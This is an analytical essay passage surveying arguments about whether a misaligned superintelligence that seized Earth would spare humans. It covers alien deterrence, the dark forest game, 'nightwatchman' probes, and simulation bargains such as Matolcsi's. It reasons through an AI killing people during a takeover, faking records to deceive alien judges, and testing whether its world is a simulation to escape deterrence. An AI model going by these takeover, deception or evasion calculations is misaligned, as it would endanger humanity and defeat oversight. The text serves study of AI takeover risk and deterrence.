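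The Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, suggests that our vacuum is of this kind, but the theory may fail at the energies that matter. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues identified 105 suitable experts and received answers from 20. On average, they put the probability that our vacuum can decay at 45.6 percent. The survey then asked how likely it was that, if the vacuum can decay, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. Eleven answered zero, some because the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five answered 90 percent or more, because they thought sufficiently advanced technology could do whatever physics allows. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, although the answers it describes imply at least 25 percent. With so few answers and such a deep split,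 the average doesn't mean much.

The essay *Destroying the universe* explains why vacuum decay would be hard to trigger. Doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. But that energy would have to arrive as a huge number of precisely synchronized Higgs particles converging on a region far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and ordinary collisions produce debris instead. Tiny black holes might also trigger decay, though physicists dispute this, and making them by collision could require an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Allowing for unknown physics as well, the essay puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger decay at about 25 percent.

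A one-in-four chance of losing everything would give other civilizations a strong motive to control who does high-energy physics. But an AI from Earth would be only one of many parties to watch. Attacking an AI that could already trigger vacuum decay might also cause the disaster.

### Why each might leave it to another

Even if many civilizations wanted the AI stopped, each would rather another fought the war. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, cites a recent application of it to strikes between civilizations. Forethought expects civilizations in nearby galaxies to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their defenses.

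In the simplest version, action costs c, and each of N parties gains b if at least one of them acts. If they are all alike and can't coordinate, the equilibrium probability that nobody acts is

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If the burden of acting is half the benefit of a rescue, the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent with two witnesses and 46 percent with ten, so adding witnesses makes rescue less likely.

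Real neighbors would differ. The one nearest the AI has the most to lose and can't expect anyone else to get there sooner, so it will probably act, but only to defend its own border. Stone considers two better arrangements: a single enforcer with more resources than anyone else is allowed to hold, or an agreement that everyone will act together against whoever exceeds a set limit. Either would be harder to arrange among species that evolved separately and share no history.

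### The dark forest

The dark forest argument gives a civilization a reason to attack alone and at once. It is named after Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which every civilization is a hidden hunter that shoots any other it finds. The argument assumes that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions and that a weak one may suddenly become strong. A new superintelligence fits both premises better than any human society does.

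Naudé presents the argument as a game between two players. Aliens who have found Earth can strike, which destroys Earth and makes them safer, or hold back, which gives Earth the same choice. Earth would also gain by striking, so the aliens expect an attack if they hold back, and they strike first.

In this game a strike requires no resources and always works, and nobody else is watching. Korhonen replies that a striker avoids a counterattack only if it finds every important target, hits each one hard enough, and permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and if no capable witness decides to respond. If each of these four conditions has an independent 95 percent chance of being met, the chance of a counterattack is 18.5 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 34 percent. If a counterattack would be as bad as the attack the striker fears, striking makes sense only if the feared attack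 is more likely than the counterattack. An AI would be an especially bad target because it might recover from a single hidden copy.

Dam analyzes how the possibility of unseen witnesses affects the decision to strike first. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assume that the attacker knows about everyone present. Dam drops this assumption and considers a case that seems ideal for striking first. A neighbor is certain to keep attacking, each of its attacks is 99 percent likely to succeed, and a strike against it works 90 percent of the time. If nobody else acts, a civilization that strikes can expect to exist at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing. But an unseen third party might destroy the neighbor anyway, then help a civilization that had held back or attack one that had struck. If the probability that some unseen party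 acts exceeds 44.5 percent, holding back is the better choice under some beliefs about what that party would do.

Dam proves a general version of this. An argument for striking first that assumes nothing about unseen parties fails if there is an even chance that one of them will act, unless every alternative is known to be fatal. The same limit applies to arguments for restraint. In one of Dam's examples, the striker lives longer because its strike reveals it to a weak attacker, whose attack leads a much stronger one to look elsewhere.

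A dark forest would not protect humans. Civilizations that destroy every newcomer would stop a misaligned AI, but they would have no reason to wait until humans had built one. Millidge points out that Earth has shown visible signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so its survival is some evidence that no such civilization is nearby.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought, a research organization, concludes that no government of space could rely on punishment after the fact. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbors might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. After vacuum decay, there would be nobody left to respond. And if defense is easier than attack, outsiders might be unable to stop a civilization from creating enormous suffering in its own galaxy, even if they knew about it. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and in place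 before anything went wrong.

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state. The nightwatchman would keep enough power over the new colony that nobody there could overrule it. It would monitor heavy industry and computing, check that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would forbid taking others' resources, endangering the universe and creating astronomical suffering. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. They could also ask it to enforce contracts, so a nightwatchman in Andromeda could check what Andy was really running. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the nightwatchmen would be told and would watch for attempts to use it.

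The design carries serious risks, which Forethought discusses at length. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could halt moral progress for billions of years, but making them too narrow or too easy to change would fail to stop dangerous actors. The rules are also hard to write. *AI 2040 Plan A* has a supplement on space governance that briefly suggested the nightwatchman. According to a reader's comment on the plan, the supplement describes torture and slavery as hard to define and says it might take advanced AI to work out exactly where the limits lie.

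Identical nightwatchmen would share any bug, and they would have power over every colony. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere carries a 1 percent chance that all the nightwatchmen fail, but using a hundred independent designs carries a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed. If vacuum decay is possible, one flawed design may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The nightwatchmen would also need to watch the colonies more closely than any government should be able to watch people today, perhaps monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only the narrow rules. It suggests that they might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach, although nobody would then be guarding against mass suffering.

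The scheme binds only the colonies of whoever sets it up, so it gives humans no control over other civilizations. It also would not help humans if a misaligned AI took over before the first probes left, and that AI could use the same design to keep its own colonies loyal. A nightwatchman could stop a takeover on Earth only if an older civilization had already stationed one here, like the hidden rulers that Vinding describes. Even then, under the rules that Forethought proposes, it might not intervene against an AI that seized power without causing mass suffering, unless it counted Earth as human property.

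## Whether an AI would restrain itself for fear of later judgment

Outsiders probably can't reach Earth in time to stop a takeover, but an AI that settles space should expect to meet them eventually. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the first meeting would come in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The outsiders may be stronger than the AI, or have territory and technology it wants to trade for, and they may ask what happened to the species that built it. An AI that plans that far ahead therefore has a selfish reason to keep humans alive.

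An AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, but it can't undo killing everyone. It also gives up little by sparing them, compared with what the rest of the universe offers. And if the humans who made it are alive and well, that is evidence that it can live beside a weaker party without destroying it, which its future neighbors would want to know.

### What sparing humans would cost

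Let p be the probability that some later encounter turns on how the AI treated its makers. Let L be the share of its eventual resources that the AI would lose in that encounter by having killed them, and c the share that it gives up by sparing them. Sparing pays if

p × L > c.

For the AI, the main long-run drawback of sparing people is delay. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for a light signal sent now to reach them, and cosmic expansion carries about three of them out of reach every year. A year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, and a month's delay about one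 part in 60 billion.

An AI could also do less for humans, or more. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people only as digital copies would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes giving humans a millionth, which would be the energy of about 100,000 stars if the AI held one galaxy. The table shows how large p must be in each case if the AI would lose a tenth of its resources for a bad record.

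| What the AI accepts | Share it gives up (c) | Sparing pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people as digital copies | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 6 billion |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Giving humans a millionth of everything | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| One more chance in a hundred of losing everything during the takeover | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

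Most of these thresholds look easy to clear, but an AI would still need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers an AI that has enclosed the Sun to capture its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would lose it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, if the gap can follow Earth around its orbit. A rigid shell would need to leave a whole ring open, about 4 parts in 100,000 of its area. Yudkowsky compares the smaller loss to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Fear of judgment is supposed to be the AI's reason to leave the gap, so the argument depends on whether p is really above the threshold.

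### The expensive early stage

An AI would give up much more by sparing humans at the beginning than later. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimates from memory that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would collect as much energy as the entire biosphere holds in less than a thousandth of a second, but one that still gets all its power on Earth might care about that energy a lot more.

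Soares also argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking the humans apart is easier than watching them forever. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what that person needs to live.

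Those replies assume that the AI has already won. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover is a conflict among powerful AIs. A head start of a few days barely changes how much of the universe AIs get as a group, but it could decide which of them gets it. Similarly, a weak AI might kill many people because it has no other safe way to stop them from resisting. If sparing them adds even one percentage point to the AI's chance of losing everything, p has to be above one in ten to justify it, as in the last row of the table. The AI also has to make this choice when it has had the least time to think about what other civilizations might exist.

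Redwood Research guesses that about half of all people would die in a takeover and that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent. It attributes 15 of those 25 points to industrial expansion, where a small motive to spare humans could help. Most of the rest comes from killing that helps the takeover succeed and from AIs that want people dead, and a small motive would not prevent either. These guesses also include the effect of other reasons to spare humans, such as an AI caring slightly about them for their own sake.

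An impatient AI would not worry about a meeting hundreds of millions of years away. If it valued each year only one part in a million less than the year before, it would discount a loss 200 million years from now by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁷. Even a tiny sacrifice to spare humans would outweigh that loss. But as Redwood Research points out, impatience also makes an AI less eager to take over, since much of the reward for a takeover comes late too.

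### How the AI makes decisions

Fear of later judgment can restrain even an AI that follows causal decision theory, because the judgment would be a causal consequence of the AI's actions. Killing humans creates a record, which may lead another civilization to attack the AI or refuse to trade with it. Unless humans are useful to the AI in some other way, this is its only reason to spare them, and it no longer applies if the AI learns that nobody else exists within reach or finds a reliable way to hide what it did.

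An AI that follows evidential decision theory might spare its makers or kill them. It might take sparing them as evidence that it will get along well with others, but if it believes that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, it might take killing them as evidence that it will survive.

A functional AI has an additional reason for restraint. It expects other AIs that reason as it does to treat their makers the way it treats its own, and AIs that keep weaker parties alive may be safer neighbors. But it may also be the hardest kind of AI to deter with threats. Supporters of functional decision theory generally think an agent should ignore a threat that someone makes only because they expect it to work, since nobody gains from threatening an agent that never gives in. A functional AI might therefore ignore a civilization that would start a ruinous war purely to make AIs afraid of it. This reasoning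 doesn't apply to a civilization that refuses to trade with a killer because it doesn't trust killers, since that civilization is only protecting itself.

### Whether strangers would believe the record

Sparing humans takes so little of an AI's resources that it is weak evidence of the AI's character. A ruthless AI that wanted to look decent would give up one part in 60 billion as readily as a decent one, just as a small donation reveals little about a billionaire. Other civilizations would learn more if the AI gave its makers a generous share. They would also learn a lot if it had killed its makers, because only a reckless, impatient or desperate AI would refuse to give up so little.

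The AI also controls most of the evidence. It could kill everyone, keep some DNA, and grow a happy population shortly before the visitors arrive. But this would save it very little. If it would lose a tenth of its resources by being exposed, and faking saves it a month's delay, then a one-in-six-billion chance of getting caught is enough to make faking the worse choice. No probe can overtake the light that left Earth during the takeover, so a distant civilization with good enough telescopes might have seen the oceans boil, though it would have a much harder time seeing whether the survivors were happy.

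But if other civilizations know that records are easy to fake, they may ignore them, and then the AI has no reason to spare anyone or to fake anything. An AI that had spared its makers would want its records to be believed. It could invite observers early or scatter records that would be hard to alter later. It is doubtful that this would convince anyone, because a superintelligence would have had a hundred million years to prepare the evidence.

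Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that superintelligences might not need such indirect evidence. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. One objection is that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger reveals its weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it a false mind in return. An AI can show that its makers are still alive without taking that risk. But if inspection does work, a neighbor who only wants to predict the AI's behavior can look at its present goals and ignore its past, which would matter only to those who want to punish the AI.

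### What the strangers might want

Many advanced civilizations would not care how an AI had treated humans. They would mostly have reason to police aggression against themselves, and humans might matter to them about as much as bees matter in a treaty between two countries. Even when one country objects to how another treats animals, it rarely gives up much to stop it. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in 2014, but the two countries kept trading throughout.

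Aliens who do care about justice might not take our side either. People often sympathize with the rebels in stories about creations that overthrow cruel masters, and few people think humans owe obedience to the evolutionary process that made them. One reader, commenting on Redwood Research's notes, gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance that an AI would spare humans because of aliens, including through trade without contact. The reader argues that general kindness wouldn't be enough, because the aliens would have to be so sad about losing humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

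Some strangers might even prefer a ruthless AI, as a stronger ally or as one that thinks the way they do. If q is the probability that a later encounter turns on the record in this opposite way, with the same amount at stake, the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > c.

Suppose p is one in a million and q is nine in ten million. The two nearly cancel, but with L at a tenth, the left side is still about 600 times the loss from a month's delay. If q is slightly larger than p, however, the left side is negative and the AI should kill everyone even if it would lose nothing by sparing them. Because the AI would lose so little by sparing humans, the answer depends on which of two very uncertain probabilities is larger.

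*Message to Any Future AI* has a reply to this, which it also uses against the complaint that the argument resembles Pascal's wager. An AI that spares humans can still kill them if it later meets strangers who admire ruthlessness, but an AI that has already killed them has nothing to offer strangers who wanted them alive. This is a good reason to wait, but the AI can keep most of its options open by scanning people's brains before it kills them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human minds and sell them to aliens. So the irreversibility of killing humans is a reason to preserve the information in their brains, and it protects living people only if the AI thinks strangers would see a difference between them and stored minds.

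### What "spared" could mean

The inequality does not require that the survivors live well. An AI that acts only out of fear will give up as little for humans as a judge would accept. Redwood Research notes that such an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Giving humans a millionth of everything would sacrifice 60,000 times as much as a month's delay, so p has to be 60,000 times as large to justify it.

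*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* is an open letter that gives a future AI reasons to preserve humanity. One commenter feared that such arguments replace a risk of extinction with a risk of enormous suffering, because none of them clearly encourages the AI to give people lives worth living. A rejoinder with the same main title concedes that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive now. If outsiders can't tell contented people from people whose brains the AI has altered to make them smile for visitors, fear of outsiders gives the AI no reason to make anyone content.

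### Promising to retaliate

Humans might try to raise p by making the threat explicit. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity broadcast what it knows about alignment, along with a promise. If humans build an aligned AI, it will oppose any AI it meets expanding through space that is not aligned with its own makers. It will also oppose an aligned AI whose makers knew of the promise but did not make it themselves, because they would be benefiting from the protection without contributing to it. The human-built AI would oppose another AI by going to war with it or by deliberately making large amounts of whatever it most dislikes.

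If humans lose to their own AI, they can't keep the promise, and the AI that defeated them won't keep it for them. The proposal instead relies on other species that succeeded at alignment and built the same promise into their AI, which would then punish ours. As in mutual insurance, each species takes on an obligation to the others and depends on them for its own protection.

The insurance depends on promise keepers existing, so it is worth least if alignment is so hard that nearly every civilization fails at it. Even a few promise keepers might be enough, though. If an AI from Earth will eventually border a dozen other powers, and each has an independent one percent chance of being a promise keeper, the chance of meeting at least one is about 11 percent. To estimate how much the AI would lose from such a meeting, the proposal assumes that each side's resources grow with the cube of the time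 it has been expanding, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources.

Suppose a species lives one billion light-years away, and the message and the AI's first probes leave Earth together. The probes travel at 0.9c, and the species launches equally fast probes as soon as the message arrives. When the two fleets meet, the AI has been expanding for about 1,056 million years and the species for 56 million, a ratio of 19 to 1, or nearly 7,000 to 1 when cubed. The species that most needed the message would therefore be a weak enforcer. Yet a one in 7,000 chance of losing everything is still far more than one part in 60 billion, so even this enforcer could give the AI reason to keep humans alive. If defense is as strong as Millidge argues, the species could not destroy the AI, but it might keep the AI out of its own small territory.

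One flaw in the rule is that if judges punish every misaligned AI equally, an AI that has already betrayed its makers gains nothing by sparing them, just as a robber who faces the same penalty for robbery and murder has no reason to leave a witness alive. The proposal's answer is that the AI could change its own goals to become at least partly aligned. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025) suggests a better rule. In the message, humans would ask aliens to go easier on any AI that was good to its makers, and would promise to judge the aliens' own AIs in the same way. That gives the AI a reason to behave better at every stage. Judges could also check how an AI treated its makers more easily than whether it was aligned with them, since checking alignment means finding out what the makers wanted, and they may be dead.

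Keeping the promise would require sacrifices, and it would be too late to help the victims. An aligned AI that cared only about its makers' species would have little reason to fight, unless its makers had left it unable to reconsider the commitment. A firm commitment is also dangerous. A misaligned AI might already be on its way here, and if humans announced their hostility to it while they were still weak, they could rule out a compromise.

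No one knows how to deliver the message either. *Mitigating the damage* estimates that Earth's radio signals remain legible for a few hundred light-years. It suggests using a giant mirror to make the Sun appear to blink, or bacteria with the text in their DNA, but acknowledges that the job may require an aligned superintelligence. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes using existing transmitters aimed at Andromeda, partly because the AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there. One defender of that plan compares it to shouting out of an open window that a man in your room is about to kill you, when neither of you knows whether there are police outside. The comparison underestimates the AI, because a superintelligence could calculate how faint the signal would be when it reached Andromeda and how large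 a receiver anyone there would need to detect it.

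## Simulators who reward or punish an AI

An AI that spares humans because it fears distant civilizations may wait hundreds of millions of years to learn whether it needed to, whereas a simulator could reward or punish it the same day. The AI also can't rule out simulators by searching the sky. People who hope to influence a misaligned AI this way want it to suspect that whoever runs its world is on the side of the humans in it.

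### Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed making a public promise to deter a rogue AI, such as one that only wants to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn Earth into computers to do it. If humans built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue one, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it had to decide whether to destroy mankind. He would shut the copy down if it went ahead and let it finish its calculation if it relented. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

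Nelson gave a cleaner example on the blog that contains *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build one that seizes the world to maximize its own reward. Nobody can tell which of them is competent, so they flip a coin to decide who builds it. Before the flip, Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will simulate everything Bob's AI would have seen, so Bob's AI sees the same things whoever wins. Nelson scores a ruthless takeover at 1 and a takeover that leaves people reasonable freedom at 0.999, because mercy carries a slight risk. A ruthless AI in Alice's simulation gets 0. Mercy is therefore the better choice if the AI thinks it has more than a one in a thousand chance of being in the simulation, and the coin flip could make that chance close to a half.

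The result depends on how the AI handles worlds it can't understand. Nelson's example uses a simplified version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assumes it will get no reward in any world too complicated for it to compute. A world containing Alice's superintelligence might be too complicated. If so, the AI would expect no reward in the simulation whatever it did, so it would ignore the chance that it was in one and take over ruthlessly.

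Nelson thought the chance of success was small but worth pursuing given what was at stake. An AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its programmers might have built in their own belief that the world is real. Even the philosopher Adam Elga, whose 2004 paper concluded that a villain in a similar position should let himself be deterred, was "not entirely comfortable" with this, and Nelson suspected that Elga would not actually be deterred in that position.

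In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general case "anthropic capture": an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave as its simulators would want. He treated it as a way to control an AI without first giving it the right goals. In principle, it could work even if nobody ever ran a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* adds that simulations may be nested to an unknown depth, so an AI that broke out of one could not conclude that it had reached base reality.

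An AI that accepted all this would still need to guess what the simulators wanted. David Matolcsi's September 2024 proposal is meant to give it a definite answer.

### Matolcsi's scheme

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the simulators are humans who built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. They now use a small fraction of it to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations need to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over and has not yet built much smarter successors. If computers can't do this, the humans can use real planets instead, with fake stars overhead and tiny robots keeping watch.

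When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans watch what it does next. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth, who are to live there freely for at least a billion years. It must do this before it makes itself much smarter or tests whether its world is real. After that, it may take over the rest of the universe.

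If the AI complies, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, within limits such as not torturing anyone. If it harms people or starts testing its world too early, the humans stop it and at best give it a server to run on.

The timing would protect humans in base reality. An AI that has spread through several galaxies may reasonably conclude that nobody would bother to simulate so much. By then it will already have rewritten itself, so this conclusion makes no difference to the people on Earth.

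Soares had argued that humans could not strike such a bargain without first specifying precisely what they want, which nobody yet knows how to do. Matolcsi thinks the AI could guess, since its training consisted largely of predicting what humans would approve of, and "leave people alone" is a much simpler request than "build a perfect world". Under the suggested terms, the reward of ten planets shrinks in proportion to the number of people killed. An AI would still get two planets if it left only a small population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran digital copies of them that had experiences like ours. An AI could also get up to ten extra planets for improving Earth in ways that its inhabitants don't really object to.

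These payments would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself. Killing half of humanity would reduce the payment by five planets, but if it raised the AI's chance of winning the reachable universe by one part in a billion, the expected gain would be about two trillion stars. This assumes 100 billion stars in each of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, or about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total. Matolcsi concedes that the scheme would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped it win.

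### Working out the payoff

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally. Let s be the probability that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. Sparing Earth earns ten planets in a simulation and costs one in base reality, so it pays if

10s > 1 − s,

which means s must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

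Other simulators would complicate this. Soares asks why they should reward kindness to humans when they could just as well reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is in base reality, a 10 percent chance that humans are running the scheme, and a 6 percent chance that someone else is running the opposite scheme, offering ten planets for killing everyone. The remaining 24 percent covers simulators who don't care what it does. On average, sparing Earth then gains the AI 0.4 planets from simulators and loses it 0.6 in base reality, even though the chance of friendly simulators is above 1/11. Matolcsi thinks that a successful humanity would stand out as the party most likely to simulate this moment in Earth's history, but admits that an AI might think of other candidates.

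The AI may also have to give up much more than one planet. Nelson warned in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) that simulators may be unable to offer enough if the AI's goals are linear and even a small change of plan loses it some minimum amount. By the figures used earlier, a month's delay in leaving Earth would put about a third of a galaxy out of reach. An AI that thinks it is as likely to be in a simulation as in base reality would want at least that much in return. Matolcsi accepts this and would have the simulators offer more. Even if rival civilizations make the AI lose one part in a hundred million of what it could reach for each year of delay, simulators could make up the loss with a small fraction of their resources.

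An AI might also weigh its choices by how much of reality they affect. In base reality it could control billions of galaxies, while in a simulation it controls only whether it gets a reward. It could therefore decide to act as though it were in base reality, whatever the odds. That makes sense when the whole universe is at stake, as when the AI is deciding whether to take over. It doesn't settle what to do about one planet, because then the AI is comparing one planet in base reality with a reward of ten planets outside the simulation. But under this weighting, the number of simulations no longer matters. If humans had a 1 percent chance of success and would give ten million planets as rewards if they succeeded, the expected total reward would be 100,000 planets, however many simulations they ran.

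| Number of simulations | Payment in each | Chance that the AI is in one | Expected gain for each planet of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million planets | 1% | 101,000 planets |
| 1,000 | 10,000 planets | 91% | 101,000 planets |
| 1 million | 10 planets | 99.99% | 101,000 planets |

The last column is the same in every row because more simulations mean a smaller reward in each. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares says the simulations therefore add nothing, and that the real proposal is for surviving humans to reward AIs in worlds where humans lost. Oliver Habryka agrees that this trade is the core of the idea. Matolcsi accepts that the number of simulations is irrelevant to a perfect maximizer, but doubts that the first AI to take over must be one. Many people would respond differently to a near-certain modest prize than to a 1 percent chance of an enormous one. An AI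 might too, and dividing the reward among more simulations takes few extra resources.

Lucius Bushnaq objects in the same discussion that an AI that won could also run simulations of its own youth, in which nobody rewards kindness to humans. If humans had a 1 percent chance of success and would run a million simulations, the AI would need only about ten million, which could be short and crude, to make its younger self 99.9 percent sure that it wasn't in a human one. But if the AI judges outcomes by how many planets it gets, adding simulations where its choice earns nothing doesn't change how sparing Earth compares with destroying it. To change that, the AI would have to reward its younger self for refusing to spare Earth. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to offer more than humans, because some people would gladly give several planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets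 equally wouldn't trade several for one.

AIs whose goals take only limited resources to satisfy are easier to bargain with. If an AI only wants to survive or finish some bounded task, one more planet in base reality is worth almost nothing to it, while a simulator can take away everything it cares about. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to hand power to a successor aligned with humans, keeping enough protection and space for itself. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be sure to survive, one that merely spared Earth would have a 50 percent chance, and one that harmed people needlessly would have at most a 25 percent chance. Suppose handing over power adds one percentage point to the AI's risk of destruction in base reality. The AI should still hand over power rather than merely spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 2 percent.

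### Whether the AI could tell

Soares expects an AI to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run. The AI could test for that power with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. If it receives the factors of an enormous number, it can check them and infer that someone had the computing power to find them. It could also make very skilled trades on the stock market and see whether prices react as they would if millions of real people were trading.

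Those tests would expose a simulation run on today's computers, but Matolcsi assumes simulators who own galaxies and could alter what the AI sees or even thinks. The AI also can't know how much computing power exists outside its world, where physics might be different. If it starts an elaborate test before binding itself, it has already broken the rules.

Simulators could also make an AI doubt its other conclusions. For example, an AI might estimate that humans were so unlikely to succeed that it could ignore them. The simulators could create versions of humanity even less coordinated than ours, so that an AI facing incompetent humans could not infer that all humans are incompetent. They could also simulate a smaller universe, which would make the AI wonder how large the real one is. Matolcsi has moral doubts about tampering directly with the AI's thoughts.

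Matolcsi wants the simulators to create only beings who will end up glad to exist. But a permanently miserable AI could then infer that it was not in a human simulation and that it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi would keep the rule anyway and hope that such an AI never arises.

### How rare success might be

The rewards have to come from worlds where humans succeeded at alignment, and Soares doubts there are enough of them. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality. Even if humans have a 20 percent chance of success, it doesn't follow that they succeed in 20 percent of the branches that split off from today. You can be unsure whether alignment is too hard for present-day humans even if the answer is the same in nearly every branch. Soares compares this to thinking there is a one in a billion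 chance that something can travel faster than light, which wouldn't lead you to conclude that one photon in every billion does so.

Suppose success would have taken 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. Humans would then succeed in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares says the survivors could not get the losers even one star by trading away everything they had. This is correct, since 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars would get the losers only about a twentieth of one. The survivors could get them a whole star only if success took about 71 coincidences or fewer.

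People need far less than a star, however. A twentieth of the Sun has the mass of about 17,000 Earths. If sparing humans meant the AI lost only one planet's worth of matter, survivors could compensate it at 75 coincidences with about one part in 17,000 of their universe. If they were willing to give just a billionth of their universe, they could compensate it for ten Earths at up to 55 coincidences.

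The AI's loss from delay sets a tighter limit. If sparing humans delays the AI by a month, it loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Survivors who gave up everything they owned could make up for that loss only at 35 coincidences or fewer. If they gave up a millionth of what they owned, the limit would be 15.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, argues in the comments on Matolcsi's post that changing a few quantum events decades ago could change whether a takeover happens, and he uses Soares's own career as an example. A single quantum event around the time Soares was conceived could have caused a different person to be born. If Soares thinks his work reduces the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, then such changes can alter the outcome in at least about that share of branches, which is far more than one in 4 × 10²². Greenblatt admits the argument is rough and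 that one in ten billion would still make trade difficult. In exchange for a month's delay, the survivors would need to give up a sixth of everything.

Soares answers that the number of coincidences needed to save the world depends on when the branches split. Fifty years ago, 75 would very likely have been enough, because different people would have been born. By the time people can hear the AI's factories approaching, it is far too late. Soares's best guess, which he held loosely, was that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 if the split happened today. Matolcsi sees no reason to start from today, because humans whose history diverged from ours two centuries ago could also reward the AI, as long as they reason about AI much as we do.

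But those humans would be strangers. People in a branch that split from ours last year would remember us and want to save us, but if our world is doomed, theirs almost certainly is too. Survivors from older branches are more common, but they have many more lost worlds to choose from and less reason to choose ours.

### Whom the survivors would pay

A misaligned AI in a lost world might want paperclips, gold obelisks or something nobody has thought of. If survivors had to divide their reward among all possible goals, little would go toward each. Matolcsi replies that simulators can let an AI develop, find out what it wants, and reward it with that.

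The AI that the simulators reward doesn't need to have the same goal as the one in base reality. Suppose there are only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in base reality and the other is in a simulation, but neither knows which it is. If giving up a planet earns ten in the simulation and nothing in base reality, Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. The simulators then save the real planet without providing anything that the AI in base reality wants.

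Soares thought an AI that really exists could be confident that it wasn't in one of these simulations. The simulators have to guess what happened in other branches, and most of the histories they think plausible never happened anywhere, so they would almost never simulate a particular real AI. Each extra bit of uncertainty in their guess halves how often they simulate a given AI, and Soares thought there could easily be fifty extra bits, or even a thousand. Fifty bits would reduce the reward by a factor of a quadrillion.

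Matolcsi proposed a bet on this with a panel of judges, and Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. The simulators can wait until a species evolves naturally in their territory and is about to launch a misaligned AI, so they don't need to invent histories. That species is as real as any other, so its AI has no grounds for thinking itself special. Soares also granted that even imperfect simulations could work if they were convincing, because AIs as a group would get more resources by accepting the deal.

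But Soares thinks the disguise is pointless in this version, because aliens who live nearby could introduce themselves and buy the humans from the AI. This is much the same as an AI storing human minds in case aliens want them later, and Soares expects the outcome to be "weird rather than nice", since the buyers might want humans for their own purposes. Matolcsi would still run some invented simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens live within reach.

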